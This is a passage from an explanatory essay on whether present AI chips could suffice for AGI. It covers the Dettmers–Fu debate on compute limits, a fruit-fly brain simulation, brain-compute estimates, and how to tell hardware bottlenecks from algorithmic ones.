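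Dan Fu, who works on making AI software run efficiently, replied the same month in *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. He agreed that physical limits exist but argued that developers were still far from them. Some large training runs used only about a fifth of their chips' computing capacity, although engineers had done much better on older hardware. Developers had also trained the models of 2025 on clusters built a year or more earlier, so finished models lagged behind the available hardware. Fu multiplied the gains available from more efficient use, newer chips and larger clusters, and concluded that developers could soon have tens of times more compute.

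Dettmers and Fu disagree partly about the goal. Dettmers's AGI must also do physical work, so it depends on robots and on real-world data that is slow and expensive to collect. Fu mainly had software and other computer work in mind. AGI defined as matching an adult across cognitive tasks is closer to Fu's version.

Progress over the following year supported Fu's view of the near future. Models improved quickly on existing kinds of chips, and according to Kaplan, many did so with moderate amounts of compute. Dettmers could still be right about the longer term, because chip utilisation can't exceed 100% and storing a number takes at least one bit. But his argument is about how efficiently chips perform each operation. If methods keep reducing the number of operations a task needs, models can keep improving even if chips stop improving.

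### What would show that present chips cannot suffice

An ordinary chip can run any program that a digital neuromorphic chip can run, and it can imitate an analogue one to within the analogue chip's own noise, though it may need more time, memory and energy. Anyone who claims that present chips can't produce AGI therefore has to show that they would need more of these than we could provide.

Neuroscience could supply part of that evidence. If simulations of small animals' brains reproduced the animals' behaviour only when programmers added detailed chemistry to simple model neurons, that would support the highest estimates for the human brain. So far there is some evidence against this. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated more than 125,000 neurons of a fruit fly's brain using very simple model neurons and a map of their connections. The simulation correctly predicted many of the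 neurons involved in feeding and grooming. It didn't cover learning, though, and a fly's neurons may be simpler than ours.

If the brain needed 10²¹ FLOP per second, matching it in real time would take a million H100s and 700 megawatts, the output of a large power station. At 40% utilization, those chips would take 75 years to perform 30 years of the brain's computation. New hardware would then be close to essential, unless someone found a method that needed much less computation than the brain's.

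Progress on present chips could also stall. Flat scores despite much larger training runs wouldn't show that the chips were the obstacle, because a missing algorithm would produce the same result. Researchers could distinguish the two by running the same learning method on new hardware that gives them far more computation for the same money. If ability starts to rise again, the old chips were the obstacle; otherwise, the method was.
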